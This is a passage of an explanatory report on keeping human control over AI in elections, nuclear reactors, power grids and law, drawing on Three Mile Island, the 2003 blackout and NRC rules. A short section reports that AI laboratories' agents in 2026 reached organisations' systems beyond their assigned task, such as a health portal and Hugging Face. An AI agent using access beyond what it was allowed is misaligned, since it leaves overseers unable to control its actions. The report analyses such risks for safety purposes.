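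People also tend to know which side a partisan newspaper is on and can allow for it. Chatbots present themselves as neutral and have users in every party, so a false statement about a candidate's record could mislead her supporters, her opponents and undecided voters. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, warned that even weak biases could significantly affect what a population believes because so many people use these systems. Errors in a shared model, like those of the AI delegates discussed earlier, may all favour the same candidate, unlike the mistakes of many separate advisers. Asking a second chatbot may not help much, since the Dutch authority found the same tendency in chatbots from four companies.

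A company can also change its AI model without voters noticing. The *Science* study compared two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart. OpenAI's additional training made the newer version 3.5 points more persuasive and reduced the share of its claims that were accurate by 12.5 percentage points. The researchers could not see what that training involved.

CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that before the midterms, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built in, in answers to 78% of the Princeton team's requests for voting advice. About a week after election day, it cited that source in none. The researchers had put the later questions in the past tense, which may explain some of the change. Readers can check whether a newspaper has changed its line by comparing this week's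 edition with last week's, but a voter who gets a different answer from a chatbot cannot easily tell whether the cause was her wording, a new source, a new model or chance.

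## AI in the design, licensing and operation of nuclear power plants

Nuclear reactor operators may have only seconds to check a machine's answer, much less time than voters and legislators usually have. Engineers therefore long ago gave some of the most important decisions to automatic equipment that follows fixed rules and doesn't wait for approval. Nuclear plants began using AI only recently, and so far it mostly helps people find and write documents. Some developers and officials want it to help run reactors too, and US rules are beginning to allow for plants with few or no operators on site.

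### Who and what controls a reactor

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, splitting uranium atoms heats water that flows in a closed loop. This water passes through steam generators, where it turns a second supply of water, the feedwater, into steam for a turbine. Ordinary control systems keep temperature, pressure and water levels near their targets by adjusting valves, pumps and control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Licensed operators supervise all this from a control room, change the power level and deal with faults.

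The reactor protection system is separate from the ordinary control systems. It typically has four sets of sensors, and if two of them show that the plant has passed a preset limit, it drops the control rods into the core within seconds. Other automatic equipment starts emergency pumps. Operators can shut the reactor down earlier than the protection system would, but they cannot normally stop a shutdown once it has begun. Safety standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) require designers to prevent the control systems from interfering with the protection system, for example by keeping the two physically apart.

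The last layer is a set of physical barriers, which work without anyone making a decision. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a thick steel vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water, and a containment building surrounds all of these.

### A loss of feedwater, layer by layer

If the main feedwater pumps stop while a large reactor is at full power, the steam generators start to boil dry and soon cannot remove enough heat from the reactor. Even after the reactor shuts down, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6% of full power at first and still more than 1% an hour later. For a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts at first and more than 30 an hour later, so the plant needs another source of cooling water.

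| Layer | What it does after the pumps stop | Where AI could advise or act | How AI could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Speeds up any pump still running and lowers reactor power | Advise that a pump is wearing out; act by setting pump speeds | Compensate for a fault so smoothly that nobody notices it |
| Operators | Find the cause and follow emergency procedures | Advise on likely causes and the right procedure | Name the wrong cause and lead them to stop a pump they need |
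| Protection system and emergency pumps | Drop the control rods and start backup feedwater | Nowhere at present, because fixed rules do this | Corrupt a sensor reading or a limit, if a connection exists |
| Physical barriers | Hold in radioactive material if the fuel overheats | Advise on wear, using inspection data | Miss a crack, so that engineers postpone a repair |

AI can cause an accident without controlling any equipment, because bad advice can lead operators to make mistakes. Poor information misled operators at Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, which began with a loss of feedwater and involved no AI.

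### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds. Backup feedwater pumps started too, but someone had left their valves closed, and the operators didn't notice for eight minutes. Meanwhile, a relief valve had opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck open, so the reactor's own cooling water was escaping. A lamp on the control panel went out, which showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

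Emergency cooling pumps started automatically after about two minutes, as designed. The operators soon cut the flow sharply. An instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. But the level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank, while the reactor as a whole was losing water. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

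The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. A machine that refused their command to cut the cooling would probably have saved the reactor. The operators had formal authority over the plant and could work every switch, but they had much less effective control than they thought because they misunderstood the plant's condition.

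The commission put much of the blame on training, procedures and the design of the control room, where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. It found that a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977 and that operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

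People have also rescued reactors in situations no designer had planned for. After the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daini plant in Japan, about 200 workers laid some nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restore power to the cooling pumps. People are most valuable in slow, unfamiliar emergencies, while fixed rules work best when events are fast and foreseeable. Supporters of AI hope it can help with both kinds of emergency, but it has no record of helping in a real nuclear one.

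### What AI does in plants today

During 2026, companies offered AI tools to nearly all 94 reactors in the United States, and most accepted, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. The tools mostly search for and write paperwork. Plants must document how they follow the rules and how they responded to each problem, and experienced employees who know where to look in these records are retiring faster than new ones arrive.

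In August 2026, the start-up Atomic Canyon and industry groups opened the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the whole US nuclear fleet, as Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, had taken part in a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Atomic Canyon downloaded 53 million pages from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to teach its models the industry's vocabulary. In November 2024, it had announced an earlier product for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, which runs the software on its own on-site processors.

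Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or long term, because of the risk and the regulations. His company sells document tools, so he has no product of that kind to defend, but his view does not bind anyone who wants AI to make those decisions.

Plants also use AI for monitoring and maintenance. Constellation and Southern Nuclear worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on software that forecasts how close the fuel in boiling-water reactors will come to its thermal limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. Other software sorts the thousands of fault reports that a plant's workers write every year so that engineers see the serious ones first.

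A search tool can make a plant safer. If an engineer at Three Mile Island had been able to search for cases of similar relief valves sticking open, a good tool might have found the reports from Davis-Besse. But a tool that missed those reports could have done harm, because the engineer might have concluded that such a valve had never stuck open. She would need to know which records the tool had searched, and to remain somewhat doubtful if it found nothing.

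### Experiments with learned control

Researchers have tried to control reactors with neural networks since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Several studies found that these controllers followed changes in power demand better than conventional ones with fixed settings. But most were trained on a single plant, and there is little evidence that they would work on another.

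*Agentic Physical AI* tests a more general approach on simulated reactor-control tasks. The researchers trained a language model with 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on 1,000 to 100,000 artificial examples of how to reach a target power level, and judged it by how its commands affected the simulated reactor. The model's results varied widely and included some extreme errors when it was trained on few examples. Training on the largest set reduced the variance by a factor of more than 500.

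The training examples were split equally among four ways of moving the control rods, but the trained model used one of them about 95% of the time without being told to. The model became more consistent as this preference developed, so it may be a good one. A regulator would still want to know why the preference arose and whether it would persist in an emergency.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) gives the learned software a narrower role. A digital twin is a computer model that follows the state of a real plant, but here the plant, a reactor cooled by molten salt, was also simulated. Software trained by reinforcement learning chose the power level and decided when to service the pumps based on their wear. A conventional algorithm checked each power target against limits on temperature and pump flow, and changed it if necessary, before it reached the plant. The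 researchers tested the system over a simulated year of operation and under sudden changes in the plant's conditions. The main benefit of this design is that a mistake by the learned software should cost money rather than damage the reactor, as long as the checking algorithm and its model of the plant are right.

Simulators leave out what their programmers didn't know about or thought unimportant, such as a lamp that shows the signal sent to a valve instead of the valve's actual position. Tests on real reactors have barely begun. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University changed a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. Purdue's research reactor has a licensed power of 10 kilowatts, hundreds of thousands of times less than a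 large commercial reactor. Remote and automatic control also doesn't require AI, so the test provides more evidence about communications and conventional automation than about whether a learned controller can be trusted.

### Why learned software is hard to qualify

A reactor can run for years without needing its protection system, so engineers cannot find out how reliable the system is by waiting. They can test it on simulated emergencies instead. If it fails in a share p of emergencies, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a given value, they need this many tests without a failure:

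$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that the software has a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. A computer can run them, but the results are only useful if the tests resemble real emergencies. At Three Mile Island, closed backup valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading lamp coincided, and a test designer would have had to think of that combination. Retraining the software also changes its behaviour, so the engineers would have to repeat the tests.

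Conventional software has the same problem with testing, but engineers can also inspect its rules. They can read a rule that shuts the reactor down when the water in a steam generator falls below a set level, and trace that level to the calculation that justified it. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers can study these numbers, but they cannot yet use them to prove that the network will act correctly in every emergency.

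Redundancy may help less as well. Suppose each of the protection system's four channels fails to detect 1% of emergencies, and two must detect one to shut the reactor down. If the channels fail independently, the whole system misses an emergency only when at least three of them fail:

$$4 \times 0.01^3 \times 0.99 + 0.01^4 \approx 0.000004$$

That is four missed emergencies in a million. If all four channels run the same learned model and fail on the same patterns, the system misses 1% of emergencies, or 2,500 times as many. Identical conventional software can also fail in every channel at once, which is why regulators may require a different kind of backup. A learned model could have such a backup too, but then the proof of safety would depend mostly on the backup.

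The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint principles on AI in September 2024. They advise developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and to design the plant so that it stays safe if the AI fails. A document assistant whose work an engineer checks needs much less proof of safety than software that moves control rods. The principles are advisory and set no numerical standard for learned systems to meet. They fit well with the IAEA's older requirement to separate control systems from protection systems. That separation would allow AI into ordinary control systems long before it could replace the rules that shut the reactor down.

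### The forecast of less than 5% human intervention

In December 2025, Rian Bahran, the US Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, spoke at an IAEA symposium in Vienna. On one of his slides, he predicted less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations", according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*. He said his department was developing AI that would interpret a plant's data in real time, notice small deviations early and recommend action. He also expected AI to design reactors with minimal human intervention, "but of course, with humans in the loop".

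The meaning of the 5% depends on what is counted. If it refers to the small adjustments in a plant that runs at steady power for months, some existing reactors may already be close to it, because conventional control systems make most of those adjustments. If it refers to decisions about tests, repairs and unusual readings, reaching it would remove most of the work of operators and engineers. Bahran's spoken description, in which software recommends actions, is considerably more modest than the second reading of his slide.

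Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, told 404 Media that the figure showed "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". She said this was unheard of in other safety-critical fields, where the usual frameworks emphasise meaningful human control. Her criticism needs some qualification, because the protection system has always acted without a human in the loop, and Three Mile Island shows why. It applies more strongly to software that learns, because engineers cannot check such software in the same way.

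Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who has worked with the IAEA and the NRC, attended the talk. She worries that small AI errors could cascade into a serious accident and that people could lose the know-how to respond. Bainbridge's warning about operators who only watch applies especially here, since the remaining 5% would presumably include the cases the software could not handle. Nuclear operators already train extensively on simulators, which can make up for some of the lost practice.

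Bahran's slide is a forecast, not a binding policy. His department promotes and funds nuclear technology, but the NRC decides whether a commercial plant may operate.

### Safety documents written with AI

Before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor, the developer has to show how the plant would respond to events such as a loss of feedwater. Its staff check the analysis and ask questions, often for years. Developers see this work as an obvious job for AI. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company was using AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits. TerraPower is building its first reactor, Natrium, in Wyoming.

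Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory, also use AI to draft regulatory and safety documents. One of them, Jackson Harter, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI "can maybe get you between 70 and 90% of the way there". He added that the expert must examine the result and is ultimately responsible for it. In his view, the time saved lets his team work more on the safety measures themselves.

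The AI Now Institute objects that a safety analysis is valuable mainly because of the thinking that goes into it. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that engineers and regulators find out whether a plant is safe by going through the licensing process, and that AI which produces the documents quickly could bypass that process. Suppose an AI draft states that backup feedwater will reach the steam generators within 30 seconds, a figure taken from a similar plant, when the pumps in this design need 60. Because the draft reads well, an engineer editing it might not think to ask where the figure came from, which she would have known if she had worked it out herself.

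Harter's answer relies on the expert noticing such things, but the earlier evidence on automation bias suggests that experts often don't. His 70% to 90% is also an informal estimate, and the draft doesn't show which part is missing. However, human authors also copy wrong numbers from old applications, and much of a licence application is routine description that nobody learns anything by retyping. The objection is strongest for the parts that explain why the plant is safe.

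AI can help with those parts if other software does the physics calculations. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist at the University of Wyoming, leads a project with INL that uses a language model to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. The model passes data between established simulation programs and catches common errors, but the programs do the calculations. An engineer or the NRC can therefore rerun a calculation without the AI to check the answer.

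The NRC is also adopting AI. In September 2026 its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, said she wanted inspectors to spend less time on administration and reviewers to find information faster, without compromising "the quality or independence of our regulatory decisions", as FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported. But if a developer used a model to write an analysis and the NRC used a similar model to find its weak points, both might overlook the same mistake.

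A good review depends more on the NRC's staff than on its software, and the agency is losing people. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 full-time employees. In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. NRC veterans told ProPublica that the Trump administration was limiting oversight in dangerous ways. The NRC maintains that its reviews remain independent, and repeated this in October when it allowed developers to reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects.

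Faster writing is a problem when there are fewer experienced reviewers, even if AI drafts are as accurate as human ones, because the NRC might be able to review five applications a year carefully but not twenty. The NRC could reduce this risk by asking applicants to link every safety-relevant number to the calculation behind it, which would be useful whoever wrote the text.

### Who may operate a reactor in the United States

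The rules for existing American plants are written for a crew in a control room. Under section 50.54 of the federal regulations, only licensed operators may handle the controls, meaning the equipment that directly changes the reactor's power. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls at all times.

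The NRC strictly applies its rule that a licensed operator must be at the controls of an operating reactor. In April 1994, all the licensed operators at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina left the area around the controls for five to ten seconds while the reactor was at full power. A colleague without an operator's licence noticed at once and called one of them back, but NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* still lists the incident as a violation.

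The minimum crew sizes date from a rule of July 1983, four years after Three Mile Island. A plant can request an exemption, and the NRC recognises in its guidance on such requests that automation and new designs will probably change how many people a plant needs and what they do. In 2021, for example, the NRC accepted a plan by the company NuScale to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with a crew of three.

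A new set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Developers of future plants can choose Part 53 as an alternative to the old rules, which remain in place for existing plants. Developers who choose it propose their own crew sizes for NRC approval. Part 53 divides plants into two classes, depending on whether they need people to keep an accident under control.

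| | Existing plants (Part 50) | Part 53, plant that relies on operators | Part 53, plant that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew size | Fixed minimum, unless the NRC grants an exemption | Proposed by the developer, with supporting analysis | Enough to monitor the reactors continually |
| Operators' licences | Individual, from the NRC | Individual, from the NRC | General licence that comes with the job |
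| Place of work | Control room, with someone at the controls | Wherever the approved plan allows | Wherever the approved plan allows |

To qualify for the last column, a developer must show that the plant meets its safety criteria without human action. According to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile, the plant's safety features must also be ones that no credible human error can disable. A plant like Three Mile Island would fail this test, since its operators could turn down the emergency cooling. The criterion concerns human errors, but a developer who wanted AI to run a plant that qualifies would have good reason to protect the same features from the AI.

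Operators at these plants don't need individual NRC approval. Anyone whose job may involve handling the controls has a general licence, provided they complete the company's training and examinations, which the NRC must approve in advance. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls this a significant improvement for smaller or more autonomous reactors, because rules written for large plants can otherwise become one of their main costs.

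Part 53 still reserves some powers for people. In either class of plant, operators must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are, which leaves room for remote operation. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence terms to protect the public only if a licensed operator approves. The crew must also have access to an engineer for situations that its procedures and training do not cover, such as the one at Fukushima Daini.

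A reactor may change its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as demand from the power grid. *Facility licensee requirements*, a section of the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, requires that an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator be able to refuse an unsafe demand at once. The operator is "on the loop", supervising the changes without having to approve each one. The provision neither requires nor forbids the use of AI in the automated system.

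### Microreactors with nobody on site

The NRC wants to go further for microreactors, which might power a mine, a military base or a remote town. Its *Proposed Part 57* would let developers include off-site or autonomous operation in their designs. It would also replace full-time resident inspectors with targeted inspections, and could allow reactors within population centres. POWER Magazine reports that a single licensed operator could oversee a fleet. The public comment period ended in June 2026.

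These reactors would have to be much less dangerous than today's. A developer would need to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, about as much as a CT scan of the abdomen, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The reactor could contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, compared with roughly 100 in a large plant. Many of the designs would cool themselves by gravity and natural circulation, so no one would have to act if the pumps failed.

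If that works, an operator's inattention matters much less, and requiring a full crew would add cost for little benefit. The case for autonomy here rests on the reactor's physics rather than its software. It weakens if the reactor is larger or its cooling depends on equipment that software can switch off.

Fleet operation would also make it harder for one person to keep control when many reactors need attention at once. An operator might watch 20 reactors, each of which needs her attention for 15 minutes once a month, and have almost nothing to do on a normal day. But if a faulty software update causes the same alarm at all 20 sites, and each takes 15 minutes to deal with, she will not reach the last one for four and three-quarter hours. Shutting them all down immediately should be safe, but it could leave a remote town without heat or light in winter. Her employer would need spare operators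 on call and a way to undo the update. Without resident inspectors, the NRC might not find out whether the employer had either until after the incident.

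## AI in power grids and other essential services

Grid operators can't make a troubled grid safer by shutting it down, as reactor operators usually can, because a shutdown is the failure they are trying to prevent. They have to keep the power on while they work out what is wrong, and they see most of the grid only through software. Some of that software now uses AI, mainly for forecasting. The largest blackout in US history, in August 2003, involved no AI, but it shows how operators can have access to every switch and still lose control because a computer failed and nobody noticed.

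### Why grids strain human control

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants must generate it at the moment people use it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that any imbalance between generation and use changes the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles per second in North America. Large deviations can damage turbines. If the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

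Power spreads over every available path in a grid, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When one line fails, its load moves at once to the others and may overload them. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one major line or generator. After each loss, they have to restore that margin before another occurs.

A grid can become unstable within a few sixtieths of a second, so protective relays disconnect faulty equipment by fixed rules without waiting for a person. Human operators are supposed to handle problems that develop over minutes or hours, but nobody can watch a whole grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, reports roughly 1,250 generating units in the organisation's area. Control-room software reduces the measurements from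 all this equipment to screens and alarms, and an operator who hears no alarm will normally assume nothing is wrong.

### What AI does on the grid today

| Function | Who or what acts | Use of AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays disconnect equipment in a fraction of a second | Little or none, since relays follow fixed rules |
| Conventional dispatch | Ordinary programs adjust power plants' output | None needed |
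| AI forecasting | People and ordinary programs act on the forecast | In use at ERCOT and some utilities |
| AI recommendation | An operator decides whether to follow the advice | Proposals and tests |
| AI dispatch | The AI changes power plants' output itself | Proposals and research |

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine learning to forecast, from two hours to a week ahead, how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large, flexible customers will use. These forecasts influence how operators run the grid, although the models don't control any equipment. If a model predicts full batteries at sunset and they turn out to be empty, operators may have too few power plants running. ERCOT averages the results of seven models, which reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes.

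AI may also help people find errors in older automation. ERCOT traced most anomalies in its real-time prices to wrong data entering the conventional program that sets power plants' output. Some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months, and ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to catch them sooner.

AI that advises grid operators is at an earlier stage. In 2025, ERCOT listed language models that recommend emergency actions, such as cutting off some customers, only as a potential use. It warned that such models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to the physics of a grid. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes plans by a US government laboratory and Amazon to test AI aids in the laboratory's control centre. In July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, including several on running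 the grid, according to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

The industry has moved cautiously. The grid operator PJM predicted in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) found utilities using it to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, while uneven or unauditable results held back wider use. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections, but this does not involve live operation.

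AI already adjusts customers' electricity use without grid operators approving each change. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, these systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Grid operators see only the combined effect of the adjustments on demand.

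### The blackout of 14 August 2003

At 13:31 that afternoon, FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, lost a generator that supported the Cleveland area and did not check whether its grid could survive another loss. Shortly after 14:14, its alarm software stalled. The operators got no warning because the system had no way to alert them when that software failed.

The main server failed at 14:41. The alarm program, still stalled, moved to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic messages to FirstEnergy's technicians, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed they had fixed it. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still not working.

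Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines disconnected after touching trees that had grown too tall. None was loaded above its rating, and the first was at only 44% of it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators did have clues. Charts in the control room showed flat lines because the pens kept repeating the last valid reading. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a brief fault on a shared line, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. It was 15:42 before an operator told the technicians that the alarms were not working. They discussed a complete restart but decided against it, partly because it would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious. The regional coordinator, which was supposed to provide a second check, could not fully identify the danger until 16:04 because of problems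 with its own software.

A fourth major line failed at 16:05:57. Relays then disconnected lines and generators to protect them, which shifted the load elsewhere. Within five minutes, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Some Americans waited four days for power, and estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

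The operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the final cascade. They had formal authority throughout and could have adjusted generators or cut off some customers, but they did not know they needed to. Once the cascade began, it moved too fast for them to stop.

### What AI could have prevented or made worse

AI might have helped FirstEnergy keep trees away from its power lines. Its staff flew over the lines twice a year, but they could not judge well from the air how close the branches were. Software that measured the gap from aerial images might have done better, though the company would still have had to send a crew to cut the branches.

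AI might also have shown how fragile the grid had become. Hendrik Hamann, an AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a government summit that operators today study only a handful of the possible scenarios, according to POWER Magazine. He said his team's models could complete some studies up to a thousand times faster. That would make it practical to check the grid after every failure. But FirstEnergy did not routinely run such checks with the tools it had, and faster software alone would not have changed that.

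AI that compared the phone calls with the frozen charts might have detected that the alarms had failed. A simple timer that sounded whenever the alarm program stopped responding would also have detected this, and engineers could test the timer much more easily than the AI.

An AI assistant could have made the same failure worse if it had used the alarm system to summarise the state of the grid every few minutes. With no new alarms coming in, it might have written fluent reports that all was normal, giving the operators another reason to dismiss the phone calls. If it could also have adjusted power plants, it would have done so using outdated information. An assistant provides an independent check only if it gets its data from a source other than the alarm system.

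### Many operators, one supplier

In 2003, the backup computer gave little protection because it ran the same stalled program as the main one. An entire industry could have the same problem if many utilities bought their forecasts from one company.

Suppose ten utilities each expect 10,000 megawatts of demand, and their forecasts have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 200 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error for the whole grid is

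$$200 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 632 \text{ megawatts}$$

If all ten use one model that makes the same error everywhere, the errors add up:

$$200 \times 10 = 2{,}000 \text{ megawatts}$$

If errors are normally distributed, a reserve of 1,500 megawatts would be too small about 1% of the time in the first case and 23% of the time in the second. The real difference would be smaller, because unexpected weather already causes some of the same errors in separate forecasts.

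In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. No hospital could have prevented the crash by supervising its staff better. In the power sector, Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI identified their "growing dependency" as a risk.

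Problems can also arise when grid operators use different systems. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while increasing the number of operators that had AI. The grid performed well until AI-enabled operators reached a critical mass, then did worse because operators without AI could not make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The researchers did not test what happens when everyone relies on the same supplier, and their results do not show that any real grid has reached that critical mass. RAND wants regulators to make power companies report their use of AI. These reports could also show how many companies depend on the same model.

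### AI agents outside their assigned scope

In 2026, AI laboratories' agents reached the systems of several real organisations, including an Australian government health portal and, in the OpenAI incident described earlier, Hugging Face. None of these cases shows an AI running or seizing a power grid. The health portal and Hugging Face's servers do not control grid equipment, which utilities usually keep on separate networks.

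The incidents do show that instructions alone may not keep an agent within its assigned task. Suppose a utility asks an agent to plan transformer repairs and lets it log in with an engineer's account. If that account can also open switches, only the agent's instructions stop the agent from opening them. An account that can only read maintenance records would be a much stronger safeguard.

Utilities would also have to recognise a problem quickly. OpenAI took weeks to understand its warning signs, whereas FirstEnergy had one hour between losing its first major line and the final cascade. Wilden quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If a switch opened unexpectedly, such a utility might struggle to tell whether an engineer, an attacker or its own AI agent had opened it.

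### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as valves, turbines and switches. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 2025) recommends that operators understand AI's risks, consider whether a task needs AI at all, establish rules and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

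The guidance's firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.

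CISA recommends that operators send data out of the control network for AI to analyse, without giving the AI lasting access to that network. It also recommends logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, which would help operators trace an unexpected command. Suppliers, it says, should disclose where their products contain AI and let customers switch the AI features on or off. A utility that can turn off a faulty model is less exposed to its supplier's mistakes, provided it can still do the work without the model.

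Manual control would not have helped FirstEnergy, however, because its operators did not know they needed it. The advice to monitor AI's inputs and outputs, and to set limits beyond which a conventional system takes over, is therefore at least as important as an off switch.

Keeping a human in the loop is easier in services that leave time to check an AI's decisions. A waterworks with several hours' supply in its tanks can let an operator spend ten minutes checking an AI's proposal to change a chemical dose. A grid operator asked to approve an adjustment within seconds would either respond too late or approve it without checking it. For decisions that fast, grids need fixed limits that the AI cannot change, much like the separate protection system in a nuclear reactor.

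The guidance is voluntary. It sets no general threshold for when an AI system's results are bad enough to switch it off, so each operator has to choose its own.

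## Laws that reserve decisions to people

A utility under pressure to cut costs can ignore voluntary guidance on AI, but a law can oblige it to keep people involved. The law can require a person to approve each decision (a human "in the loop"), or require only that a person supervising the software be able to overrule it (a human "on the loop").

Most of the general rules are European, and some of the most strongly worded have no legal force.

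| Rule | What it asks for | Whom it binds | When it applies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No serious decision about a person based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | Since May 2018 | Data protection authorities, and the person affected through the courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI that people can oversee, overrule and stop | Developers, with related duties for organisations that use the AI | From December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities |
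| Framework Convention on AI | Oversight of AI and remedies for harm | States that ratify it | Not yet in force in June 2026 | Mainly the states themselves |
| Council of Europe Assembly, Resolution 2662 | Democratic oversight of AI from development to use | Nobody (non-binding) | Adopted June 2026 | Nobody |
| European Parliament resolution | No purely automated political decisions | Nobody (non-binding) | Adopted November 2026 | Nobody |
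| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Human action in any nuclear launch | The US government, as a statement of policy | Since December 2024 | Mainly Congress |

### What the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk areas includes critical infrastructure and elections, but it covers only some of the AI systems used in them.

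The entry covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is software that monitors water pressure to protect a network. A forecast of electricity demand might fall outside the entry, because its main purpose is planning rather than safety. Yet the 2003 blackout showed how much damage operators can do when they have the wrong information.

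The election entry covers AI intended to influence the result of a vote or how people cast their ballots. A campaign's chatbot that argues for its candidate would qualify, but software that plans the campaign's canvassing routes would not, because voters never see its output. A general-purpose chatbot probably isn't covered either, even if it recommends the same two parties to half the people who ask, because its developer does not intend it to sway votes. The entry does not mention software that matches voter records, checks signatures or counts ballots, and the Act does not list AI that drafts legislation.

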